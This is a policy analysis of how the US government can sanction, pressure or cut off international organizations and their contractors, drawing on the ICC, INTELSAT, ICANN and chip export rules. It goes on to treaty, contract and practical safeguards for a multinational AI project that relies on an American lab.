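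In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates who had worked with Khan's office, because the ban probably violated their right to free speech. Three International Criminal Court judges are suing to overturn the order and their own sanctions under it, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

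### The prosecutor's email

The same Associated Press story reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with Khan's disconnection.

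Both versions could be accurate if Khan lost his account while everyone else kept theirs. It is unclear who decided to remove him. Microsoft may have insisted on it, or the court may have done it to protect its remaining services.

The court started looking for other software, and by October 2025 it had decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. It was still trying to reduce its reliance on American technology in September 2026, when Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, interviewed the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne about the effort. The interview's headline suggests that the US may see the court as "an institutional pilot", in which case other organizations could be next.

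A European supplier is not necessarily safer, because it may have American customers, banks or components. The Russian technology site CNews reported in September that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that supplies cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions.

### The whole court on the list

On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the court itself. *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a sanctions blog post, explains that this blocks all the court's property in the US or held by US persons anywhere, subject to licences and exceptions. DAWN (2026), a campaign group that is suing the administration, says that Americans who deal with the court without a licence, for example by handling its payroll, risk up to 20 years in prison.

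On the same day, the Treasury issued four general licences, which people can use without applying. According to the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), three concern pensions, certain detainees, and telecommunications and business software. The other allows the activities needed to keep the court running, but only for 180 days. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that American businesses therefore have about six months to end their ties.

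The State Department says the delay gives the member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns about the court, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). They have until 7 April 2027, when the licence expires.

The software licence has no end date and lets American companies supply, develop and maintain the court's business software, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. It does not require them to do so. Two weeks before the licence was issued, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court because of the sanctions. If that is right, the licence allows Microsoft to return, but the company may choose not to.

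The US has also put pressure on the court's members. *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Trump called on all of them to leave in September, and that some states had recently left. At the members' annual meeting, which began on 30 November, diplomats expected to agree on who might lead talks with Washington but not on any reforms. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van den Berg, 2026) reports that several diplomats said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be clarified. The members were far from giving in, but they were discussing a change that the US wanted.

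An AI project on the same list would be in more trouble than the court, because AI work needs far more computing power than hearing cases does. American cloud companies and chip designers would need a licence to serve the project, and its American scientists would need one to keep working for it. Its European banks might close its accounts to protect their own dollar business.

The US is unlikely to freeze the money of an organization that it belongs to and helps to run, or to order American companies to stop selling to it. If the US had also accepted a treaty worded like the UN's 1946 convention, freezing the organization's money in New York would break the treaty's promise not to interfere with its property. That promise would be a weaker argument against an order to stop sales, because a company's future deliveries are not yet the organization's property. An organization that the US had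 left or never joined would have neither US membership nor the treaty to protect it.

### The November 2026 rule on advanced chips

The US can apply narrower pressure through chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, controls what data centres do with American AI chips after buying them.

Under the main control, anyone who sells, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS decides each application on its merits. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

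Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and about 760 of these chips reach the threshold. Data centres that share their work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several linked buildings.

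Suppose the client, now employing its own scientists, has 20,000 H200s at its European seat. China is one of the 20 member states, and a company from Beijing takes part in the project. If the company can use 760 of the chips, less than 4%, the rule applies. An American supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence for the next delivery. If the company joins after the chips have arrived, the client itself needs a licence, because the rule also covers a later change of use.

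BIS can enforce this rule without prosecuting anyone, even if the client's staff are immune. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A project that needs new chips every year or two could hardly ignore that threat. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls, so the host state would have its own reasons to make the client comply.

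The text is less clear about the Chinese government's own membership. The organization has its headquarters in Europe, and a member state is not a parent company. But if the project trains a model that it will hand to a Chinese ministry or university, BIS might decide that the project is providing computing power "for" an entity headquartered in China. A careful supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

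The Beijing company could not easily avoid the problem by bringing its own machines. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China already needed a licence wherever the companies were. In January, BIS had made it easier to get a licence to send chips like the H200 to China, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. The company might therefore get such chips more easily at home than at the project's seat.

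### Why a US contractor might get chips more easily

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An international organization would probably not qualify for this exclusion, because it is not an American company and has no parent company, even if the US holds most of the votes.

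| Buyer and location | No Chinese company involved | Chinese company above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The organization, in most of western Europe | Normally no licence | Licence |
| A US lab, in most of western Europe | Normally no licence | Licence |
| The organization, in Singapore | Licence | Licence |
| A US lab, in Singapore | No licence, if the exporter reports | Licence |

A client based in Singapore could therefore have a practical reason to hire an American lab, but the lab would have to remain the real user of the machines. If the lab bought them and handed them to the client, the client would become the end user and need its own licence.

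The lab has no such advantage if a Chinese company uses the machines, because the exclusion applies only to the requirement for the five countries. The client would also give up the immunity it got by hiring its own staff.

### CERN's supercomputer

The US used similar conditions during the Cold War, when it and its allies tried to keep fast computers from the Soviet bloc. In the late 1980s, CERN bought a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest American machines of its day. American licences for supercomputers then commonly limited who could use the machine and for what. The US insisted on such controls when India bought a smaller Cray for weather forecasting in the same years.

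Such conditions were awkward for a laboratory like CERN, which worked with physicists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. CERN could invite anyone and give its own staff immunity, but a condition on the computer could still prevent a guest from logging in. The November rule restricts a present-day project in the same way, but based on where a company has its headquarters rather than where a physicist comes from.

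### Withholding money and recalling people

A member state can weaken an organization by not paying its contributions. In 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. American laws forbade funding a UN body that did this, so the US stopped its contributions, which had supplied 22% of UNESCO's regular budget. The US remained a member for another seven years without resuming payment. UNESCO took away its vote in 2013 but had no way to collect the money.

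Such a loss would harm an AI project sooner, since most of its budget would go on computing power. Suppose the project costs $5 billion a year and the US pays 40%. If the US stops paying, the other 19 members have to raise their combined payments from $3 billion to $5 billion, an increase of two-thirds, or let the project fall behind its competitors.

Governments also lend staff to international organizations and can call them back. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator at the UN in New York, was on secondment from his government when he applied for asylum in the US in 1983. He resigned from his Soviet post and wanted to stay at the UN, where his managers thought well of his work, but the Secretary-General let his contract run out. The UN's tribunal upheld the decision, reasoning that a secondment needs the lending government's consent. In 1987 the International Court of Justice found no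 error that would justify overturning the ruling.

If most of a project's 300 scientists are on loan from national laboratories, their governments can recall them one by one. Scientists who have permanent contracts with the project can choose to stay.

### Leaving the organization

Trump's January 2025 order to withdraw the US from the World Health Organization also recalled American government staff and contractors who were working with it. The US, which had been the largest donor, left a year later without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. By then the organization was cutting about a quarter of its jobs. The US has also left UNESCO twice and is due to leave a third time at the end of December 2026.

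Withdrawal would also end the US's treaty duty to give the organization immunity for anything its staff did afterwards, and the 1945 American law would normally stop protecting them too. An American grand jury could then ask an engineer about what she did after the exit. Under the usual rules on treaties, rights that arose before the exit survive it, so she could still claim immunity for her earlier official work.

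Treaties often require a country to give notice before it withdraws. When a treaty allows withdrawal but doesn't set a notice period, the default under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is 12 months. If the project finishes a new model every three months, a departing country could receive four more models in that time, unless the treaty let the other members stop sharing sooner.

A country that leaves also gives up its vote and its claim to later models. This loss matters least to a country with strong AI companies of its own. Of the 20 members, the US could leave most easily, and the others would know this whenever it asked for something.

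## What happened when earlier international bodies relied on a national firm?

Two American companies have run services that most of the world relied on. One managed INTELSAT, the satellite consortium on which Forethought modeled its AI plan, and the other, ICANN, coordinates the internet's naming system. Foreign governments worried that the US government would use each company against them. It mostly did not interfere with the services themselves, but it used its position to hold back rival satellites and to influence some of ICANN's decisions.

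### COMSAT's two jobs

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), that would not be a U.S. government agency. The president nonetheless appointed three of its 15 directors, and its officers had to be American citizens. The president also had to supervise its dealings with foreign governments and international bodies to keep them consistent with "the national interest and foreign policy of the United States". According to The IT Law Wiki, he later delegated this task to the Secretary of State.

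INTELSAT began in August 1964 under temporary agreements, which appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The agreements made COMSAT the manager, responsible for designing, building and running the satellites under a committee of members. COMSAT was also the American member of that committee and held 61% of the votes, while Britain had the next largest share, 8.4%.

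New members would reduce everyone's share, but their combined quota was capped, so COMSAT's share could not fall below about 50.6% and nothing could pass without its support. Important decisions, such as the type of satellite or a contract above $500,000, also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. The European members together held 30.5%, so they could block COMSAT on these decisions if they all agreed.

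Committee members who opposed COMSAT could not always block it for long. If the committee had not approved certain decisions about the first satellites within 60 days, COMSAT needed only 8.5% of the vote beyond its own share to pass them. Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly 8.5%.

COMSAT had a conflict of interest because it was both the manager and a voting member. It compared the bids for a large contract and recommended a winner, then cast 61% of the votes on its own recommendation.

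Other countries accepted these terms because only the US had launched communications satellites. The State Department wrote in its *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for talks in February 1964, that American bargaining power might be at its peak while this monopoly lasted. It expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organization in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

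In 1964 the Pentagon discussed reserving about half the capacity of the planned satellites for the US government, including the military. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join such a system, and the European governments together called the idea a "political non-starter". The Pentagon dropped the plan that summer and built its own satellites. The Europeans had some leverage because COMSAT needed them to invest and to connect their telephone networks.

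### Restricting help to rivals

The US wanted a single global satellite system and did not want its partners to build competing ones. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, Bundy (1965) told the agencies concerned that the president had approved a policy on helping other countries with communications satellites. The original policy ruled out help that would significantly encourage foreign systems and required recipients to promise in writing to follow INTELSAT's rules.

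*National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) set out a somewhat softer policy, under which the US could refuse to share critical technology if the recipient would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system. The policy covered launches, complete satellites and rockets, their parts, detailed drawings and manufacturing methods. Officials enforced it mainly through export licences and could investigate a buyer's true intentions.

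The policy exempted information that INTELSAT's members could claim under the 1964 agreements. INTELSAT's contracts normally let every member use the resulting inventions royalty-free, but only for INTELSAT's own system. A French engineer could therefore learn how an INTELSAT satellite worked, but the US refused to help her build a competing system.

### Symphonie

France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build Symphonie, a pair of satellites that would connect Europe with Africa and the Americas. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch them for a fee if the two sides could agree that the project was experimental. The sponsors concluded that the US would not launch a commercial successor, so they planned to use a European rocket, which was more expensive and less certain to work.

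American officials had grounds for doubting the experimental label. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that the sponsors, led by France, had unofficially described Symphonie as the first phase of an operational system. The sponsors had failed to buy several important subsystems from American manufacturers that spring. The CIA does not explain why, so the export policy may not have been the cause. The CIA expected France and Germany to develop the subsystems themselves, with further delays.

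European governments also wanted a general promise that the US would launch their satellites. In October 1970 a senior State Department official, Alexis Johnson, offered to launch them unless INTELSAT made a finding against them. COMSAT's president complained in December. Johnson replied in January 1971 (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*) and narrowed the offer, so that a proposed system would need the approval of two-thirds of INTELSAT's members.

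If all 77 members voted, 26 European supporters and allies could have blocked a two-thirds vote against a satellite, but they would need 52 votes to approve one. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the US argued that the satellite would seriously harm INTELSAT, though he committed the US to launching any satellite that was approved. In this case the company influenced its home government, which changed its foreign policy partly to protect the system the company managed.

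Europe's rocket failed in November 1971, and European governments cancelled it in 1973. France and Germany went back to NASA, which agreed in June 1974 to launch their Symphonie satellites as an experiment. If the satellites became operational, their owners would have to comply with INTELSAT's decisions. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes a contract that allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but not commercial ones. American rockets put the two satellites into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

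In July 1973 European governments decided to build their own rocket, Ariane, which eventually won most of the commercial launch market. Historians generally think American launch restrictions influenced this decision, though France had wanted an independent rocket anyway.

### The 1971 agreements

A US negotiator told the COMSAT History Project that INTELSAT in its early form was "very much a creature of the United States". The talks on a permanent organization centered on whether and how to make INTELSAT more international. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US briefing paper, the Americans proposed to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present".

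The partners objected to COMSAT's double role and to the way INTELSAT spent its money. According to the CIA, companies outside the US got none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third, and between 28% and 37% on the fourth. COMSAT also preferred to do research in its own laboratories rather than contract it out to companies in other member countries.

The members settled on new agreements in 1971. When these took effect in February 1973, a Secretary General took over finance, legal work and other administration, but COMSAT stayed on as management contractor until early 1979. The Secretary General could not supervise COMSAT and could only observe its major contract negotiations. At the end of 1976, a Director General became head of the organization and COMSAT's supervisor.

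| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US voting share | 61% | 40% on the board, and one vote per country in the assembly |
| Board decisions against US opposition | Impossible | Possible if all but three board members agree |
| Technical management | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then the Director General |
| Staff immunity | No express provision | Official acts, under further agreements |

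The US could no longer stop a decision without the votes of three other board members, even if its own share was at the 40% limit. The Director General answered to the board and not to the State Department, so the transfer did reduce American influence inside the organization.

The US kept its influence over INTELSAT from outside the organization. INTELSAT still had its headquarters in Washington, bought mostly American satellites and needed American rockets until Europe's Ariane was ready. The US had spent years discouraging its partners from building international systems separate from INTELSAT, but in 1984 President Reagan declared that such systems were in the national interest, which opened the way for American competitors.

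In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict INTELSAT's business in the US unless it became a private company. INTELSAT privatized in July 2001. A small treaty organization, ITSO, still oversees the company's public-service duties. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) explains that the organization's relationship with the company is based on a contract, the Public Services Agreement.

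COMSAT also remained the American member of INTELSAT until privatization, and the U.S. government could still instruct it in that role. *47 USC 765a*, which the U.S. Congress passed as part of the 2000 law, protects COMSAT from liability when it carries out a "specific, written instruction of the United States". An American lab that let its client down on U.S. government orders would want the same protection.

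There is no well-known case of the US ordering COMSAT to cut off a member or degrade its service, which was what the partners feared most. The US used its power mainly against countries that wanted a second system and to give American manufacturers an advantage.

### ICANN and the Commerce Department

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company founded in California in 1998. It manages the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and Iran's .ir. Until 2016 it did this under a contract with the US Commerce Department, so the US was both its home state and its client.

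Commerce checked every change to the list before it took effect, though this was normally a formality. It could also give the work to someone else. In March 2012 it decided that no bidder for the next contract, including ICANN, had met its requirements. ICANN had to bid again and won the contract that July.

The best-known political intervention concerned .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. In August 2005, after a campaign by American conservative groups, a US Commerce Department official wrote to ICANN asking it to delay approving the domain. ICANN rejected it the next year, though the letter may not have been decisive, since other governments also had doubts. An independent panel later found that ICANN had not applied its own policies fairly. The domain joined the internet's list of top-level domains in 2011. Commerce could have tried to block it then but did not.

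Foreign criticism of the arrangement grew after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. In March 2014 Commerce offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took it over. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to issue an emergency order, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. Commerce no longer checks changes to the list. A community of companies, technical experts, users and governments can now reject ICANN's budget or remove its board.

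ICANN remained a California company, which gave a state official a say over a worldwide service in 2020. The non-profit organization behind the .org domain planned to sell the domain's operator to an investment firm for $1.1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, demanded documents and then urged ICANN to refuse its consent. ICANN refused two weeks later, though it also had other reasons, including widespread opposition from non-profit groups.

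### Weinstein v. Iran

American victims of terrorism and their families had won large judgments against Iran, which did not pay. In 2014 some of them tried to collect by serving papers on ICANN that demanded control of Iran's internet domain, .ir, along with the domains of Syria and North Korea. If they had succeeded, an American court could have taken the addresses of Iranian universities, businesses and newspapers away from the institute in Tehran that manages them.

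A trial judge blocked the attempt in November 2014, ruling that a country domain was not property that creditors could seize under local law. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the result in August 2016 for a different reason. It accepted that .ir might be property, but relied on a statute that lets judges protect the interests of people who do not owe the debt.

ICANN argued that a forced transfer would damage trust in its management, and that networks in other countries might stop using its list and set up their own. The same address could then lead to different places depending on the user's location. The court accepted that this would harm ICANN and internet users around the world. The US government had also filed a brief supporting ICANN, because it wanted to preserve a single global internet.

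The ruling protected .ir but did not give ICANN immunity. The court did not hold that American judges lack power over country domains, and a case that posed less risk to other people might end differently.

American authorities have been much more willing to seize individual addresses. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 websites of a sanctioned Iranian broadcasting group, including the .com address of Press TV, Iran's English-language news channel. Press TV soon reappeared under .ir. The US could seize the .com address through an American company, but interfering with .ir would have affected a whole country's internet.

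### Sanctions and the proposals for immunity

ICANN has to obey American sanctions. If a company in a sanctioned country applies to run a new domain or to sell addresses, ICANN may need a licence from the Treasury to sign a contract. ICANN had generally applied for such licences and received them, but under its standard terms for companies that sell addresses, it had no obligation to apply. Some sellers outside the US also turned away customers from sanctioned countries, apparently because they had copied American companies' terms.

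An ICANN working group studied these problems after the handover. Some members wanted ICANN to have immunity for its main functions. The 1945 American law on international organizations is a poor fit, because ICANN is a private company without member states. But the International Fertilizer Development Center is a partial precedent. It was founded in Alabama in 1974 as a non-profit corporation, and President Carter designated it under that law in 1977.

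Opponents replied that immunity would make ICANN less accountable. The community's new powers over the board depend partly on its ability to enforce them in a California court, and companies that ICANN treats unfairly can sue it there. In 2017 the group's leaders concluded that neither immunity nor a move to another country would win enough support, and they directed the group towards narrower remedies.

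The final recommendations of June 2018 asked ICANN to:

- commit itself to seeking a sanctions licence for any otherwise qualified applicant
- look into general licences that would cover whole classes of transactions
- tell foreign sellers that American sanctions do not apply to them merely because they have a contract with ICANN
- offer domain operators a choice of governing law in their contracts

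Brazil dissented, objecting that the recommendations left American courts, lawmakers and agencies able to interfere with ICANN's main functions. It wanted ICANN to have immunity, with exceptions so that people could still hold it to its own rules. The group responded by adding a call for further discussion elsewhere but did not endorse immunity.

ICANN's board adopted the recommendations in November 2019, as part of a larger package that staff were still carrying out in 2023. The recommendations mostly concern contract terms and licence applications, so ICANN can follow all of them and still need the Treasury's consent.

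After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain, .ru, from the list. ICANN refused within days, saying it had to stay neutral, and the US did not order ICANN to comply. That April, the Treasury issued a general licence under its Russia sanctions that expressly allowed domain registration services. As with Iran, the US government put keeping the system whole ahead of using it against an adversary.

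### Why an AI lab might fare worse

COMSAT and ICANN benefited from American restraint partly because the US gained when more countries joined the same network. A telephone satellite is of little use if nobody at the other end has a ground station. But a frontier model can be fully useful to one country alone, and its government may see foreign use as a danger. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, cut off foreign users first and exempted some of them later.

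ICANN's users could also leave. The root list is short and public, so foreign networks could copy it in minutes and run their own version if the US abused its position. Both they and the US would then lose the benefits of a shared system. An AI lab's client cannot copy the lab's weights, because they are secret. ICANN also holds little confidential information that the US would want, unlike SWIFT or an AI lab.

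Relying on a national firm is also riskier when its technology changes quickly. According to the CIA's memorandum, INTELSAT's first four generations of satellites had design lives of between 18 months and seven years, so an American refusal to supply the next generation would have left members with a working system for some time. The slow pace of replacement made COMSAT's six-year handover bearable. At a lab that releases a new model every three months, a handover of that length would span 24 models.

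INTELSAT could replace COMSAT because COMSAT bought the most difficult parts from others. It bought satellites from manufacturers such as Hughes and launches from NASA, and the Director General could buy from the same suppliers. An AI lab is harder to replace because it develops the product itself, and much of its knowledge is in its employees' heads and in private code.

Under INTELSAT's 1964 agreements, COMSAT brought in technicians nominated by the members to help assess satellite designs, so some of them learned the work years before COMSAT left. An AI client could prepare a successor to its lab in the same way, by placing its own engineers there from the first day. But the US Commerce Department could require an export licence before those engineers saw the lab's technology.

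## Which treaty and contract terms reduce a home government's reach?

Only the home state can limit its own powers, so the strongest terms are promises it makes in a treaty or its own law. Governments have made such promises for nuclear inspectors, allied arms makers and a uranium company, usually with an exception for national security. A lab and its client can also partly protect themselves without the government's help, mainly by moving copies and people to the project's seat before an order arrives.

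### Permission in advance

A home state can permit some deliveries in advance, so that exporters don't have to apply for a licence. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do this through licence exceptions, which apply if a shipment meets set conditions. The exception for international organizations is in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

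The exception lets companies send goods and software to the IAEA and to Euratom, its European counterpart, for use in checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agencies may take the items to any country if they keep control of them and return them when no longer needed. But this part of the exception does not cover technology, the category that probably includes model weights.

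The terms for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would suit a lab better. They cover technology that inspectors learn by looking at American equipment or talking to people, and they also cover the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S." With similar terms, the lab's engineers could teach the client's staff without checking everyone's nationality before each seminar.

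A civil body such as the European Space Agency can qualify for a broader exception only if all its members are on BIS's list of cooperating governments. The United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify because some of their members are not on the list. The client would not qualify either if even one of its 20 members were missing from the list.

A separate licence exception covers projects that the US government runs jointly with an international organization. The lab would need a contract with a US agency and a written authorization naming the items and recipients. The project must also be "subject to control by the President by other means", so the lab would not need a licence but would be supervised more closely.

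The government can easily withdraw any of these permissions. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* makes them "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice" on grounds of national security or foreign policy. BIS can also stop a shipment already on its way. If it put AI models into the control list's temporary class, most existing exceptions would stop applying to them. A licence exception therefore saves paperwork in normal times but gives the client little protection if the government decides to stop a delivery.

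The exemption for AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is harder to withdraw because Congress required it by statute. It took effect in September 2024 and provides an exemption from the stricter rules on arms. Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, "no license is required" for approved parties in the three countries to exchange defense articles or provide defense services. The exemption therefore covers engineers' help as well as equipment and data.

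The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), which made the exemption final, reports that more than 700 British and Australian organizations had joined. The exemption still does not cover technology on an excluded list. Over three months, about 18% of licence requests for the two countries involved technology on that list, and the department took an average of 16.6 days to process them.

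The partners had to accept American rules in return. According to Holland & Knight (2024), Britain and Australia first had to align their export controls with those of the US and give it a comparable exemption. British and Australian members also agree that anything they make from American technology stays under US control if they want to send it to a fourth country. These conditions would be much harder for an AI project with 20 members to meet than they were for two close allies.

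### Promises not to block a partner

When countries build weapons together, a government that controls one component can stop its partner from selling the finished product. In 1971 and 1972, the West German and French defence ministers, Helmut Schmidt and Michel Debré, signed an agreement under which neither country would block the other's exports of jointly developed weapons except in exceptional circumstances.

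The promise had limited effect. According to Géhin and Quéau's *L'ombre d'un doute. Les divergences franco-allemandes en matière d'exportation d'armes* (2021), it covered only seven joint projects and did not make clear what would justify a refusal. In 2012 and 2014, Germany stopped German suppliers from sending parts for French armoured vehicles bound for Saudi Arabia and another country. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany halted even previously approved deliveries to Saudi Arabia, according to a Bundestag document.

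Companies began to avoid German parts. Descôtes (2019), in *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen*, complained that Germany could delay a French product over a German seal or switch, and that some applications took more than a year. As the French ambassador in Berlin, she was arguing her government's case, but her main complaint was that German decisions were unpredictable. The same worry would discourage a client from using an American lab.

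France and Germany made a new agreement in October 2019. *France-Germany industrial cooperation in the defence field*, the two governments' undated text of its principles, says they will not oppose each other's exports "except on an exceptional basis, where their direct interests or national security are compromised". A government that objects must say so within two months of learning about the proposed export, hold high-level talks and try to suggest alternatives.

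A wider treaty in 2021 added Spain and kept the same exception. Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*. The treaty text, in the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), has an extra rule for parts that do not come from a joint project. A country must approve the export of its parts without delay if they make up less than 20% of the value of a partner's weapon, again unless its direct interests or national security are at stake. If a US lab developed nearly all of a model, its share would be far above any such threshold.

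The exception for national security is the main weakness. Its wording would have allowed Commerce's order against Anthropic, because Commerce cited national security in June 2026. The 2021 treaty leaves out the words "considers necessary", which governments often use to keep such decisions to themselves. The main world trade agreement, for example, allows any action that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security. Without those words, a tribunal could ask whether national security was really at stake, but the 2021 treaty provides only for talks, not a tribunal.

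The British government does not expect membership of the agreement to change its licensing decisions. It will still assess each licence application against its existing criteria. UK government (2025) describes the agreement as creating "an expectation" that members consider joint exports favourably.

An AI treaty could borrow the treaty's exit terms. A country must give six months' notice before leaving, and its duties continue for any export if permission was requested before the country left. If a new model came out every three months, the client could receive two more versions after the US gave notice, plus any later ones it had requested before the US left. The two-month deadline for objections would be less useful, because two months is most of the time between versions and the treaty does not require deliveries to continue during the talks.

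### One company, three home states

In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which put a private company, Urenco, under their joint control. Urenco enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on important matters, such as sharing the technology with another country.

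The treaty stops any one of the three governments from giving the technology away, but it also gives each of them a veto. In 1978, for example, Dutch concerns about nuclear weapons delayed approval of a contract to supply Brazil. Urenco has a plant in each country, which limits the damage that one government can do. If the Netherlands shut the Dutch plant, the other two plants could continue. An AI project would similarly need at least two labs that could each continue alone.

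ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, also divides its work among its members, including the EU, the US, China and Russia. They make most of the parts at home and ship them to the site. When the EU stopped supporting Russian public bodies through its programmes in April 2022, it made an exception for cooperation under the ITER agreement. A large magnet left St Petersburg for the site that November.

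Russia's full membership in ITER probably helped the project get an exemption from EU sanctions, because the other members could not easily finish the reactor without Russian parts. CERN, where Russia was not a member, ended its cooperation agreement with the country in November 2024. But the EU chose to grant the ITER exemption and can change its sanctions if its governments agree.

In the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, the partners agreed to transfer the data and goods needed for the work and to handle requests quickly, but none has to make a transfer that would break its own laws. American companies therefore still needed export permission to work with foreign partners. The exception for the station in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers only certain space hardware that must reach a launch site within 45 days, not technology.

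Yet crews have lived on the station continuously since November 2000, despite deep disputes between the US and Russia. For many years, the station needed American power and Russian engines, so neither side could easily continue without the other. The client's members could try to create similar dependence by hosting computers that the lab needs for its other work. An American order would then hurt the lab too, although the government might accept that harm.

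### Would an American court enforce the promise?

A US treaty can bind the country internationally without changing what American officials or courts must do. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a Mexican man whom Texas had sentenced to death without telling him he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the US must review his conviction. The Supreme Court agreed that the US had a duty under international law to comply. But it held that Texas courts did not have to obey the ruling unless Congress passed a law requiring them to, and Texas executed him that August.

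Export controls provide a closer example. In 2007 the US signed treaties with Britain and Australia to ease trade in defence equipment. The British treaty's preamble said that it would take effect in American law without further legislation. But when the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it declared that legislation was needed, and Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty. The treaties took effect only in 2012 and 2013.

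The client should therefore ask for a statute as well as a treaty. The statute could name the organization as a lawful recipient of the project's technology and bar Commerce from overriding that status by letter. It would also need to give the lab and the client a right to sue, because the 2018 export control law limits court challenges.

Governments may prefer agreements that don't need legislative approval because they are quicker to conclude. The 2019 Franco-German agreement took effect through an exchange of notes, and the Bundestag's research service reported that the German parliament would not consider it further. A US president can make comparable agreements without the Senate's approval, but such agreements cannot normally override a statute, and a later president can usually end them.

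### What the lab and the client can do themselves

The treaty could give named engineers immunity while they stay on the lab's payroll. Governments have granted contractors immunity before, but mostly from the courts of the country where they work. In Iraq, the American-led authorities made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi courts in 2003, but the US could still prosecute its own contractors. The client needs the engineers' own government to promise them immunity. Even if the US agreed, the lab itself would have to obey American orders.

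Secondment reduces the home government's reach further. The lab lends its engineers to the organization, which makes them its staff for a fixed period. They then have functional immunity, which is easier to establish than the status of an expert on mission, and they take instructions from the organization's director. But they still expect to return to the lab, and many probably own its shares. The contract should let them stay with the organization if the lab calls them back, and should license the organization to use what they know. Without that license, the lab could sue over its trade secrets.

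A contract can also require the lab to tell the client about any government order or request, apply for a licence and challenge the order in court. These duties work best against informal requests. The parties could agree that only a binding order excuses a missed delivery, which would make it harder for the lab to use the defence that succeeded in *Eastern Air Lines*. The lab would owe damages if it delayed a model because an official had asked it to. It would still have to obey formal orders, including orders to keep silent.

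The most useful practical step is to keep a recent copy of the weights, training code and technical notes at the seat. Software customers often use escrow, in which an independent company holds the supplier's code and releases it if the supplier fails. An escrow company in California couldn't send the code abroad after a US export ban, so the copy has to leave the US beforehand. The client can then keep using the technology if supply is interrupted, but may still fall behind without newer versions.

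The members could protect stored copies by splitting the decryption key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each government would hold one share, and a set number of shares would reconstruct the key. Anyone with fewer shares would learn nothing about it.

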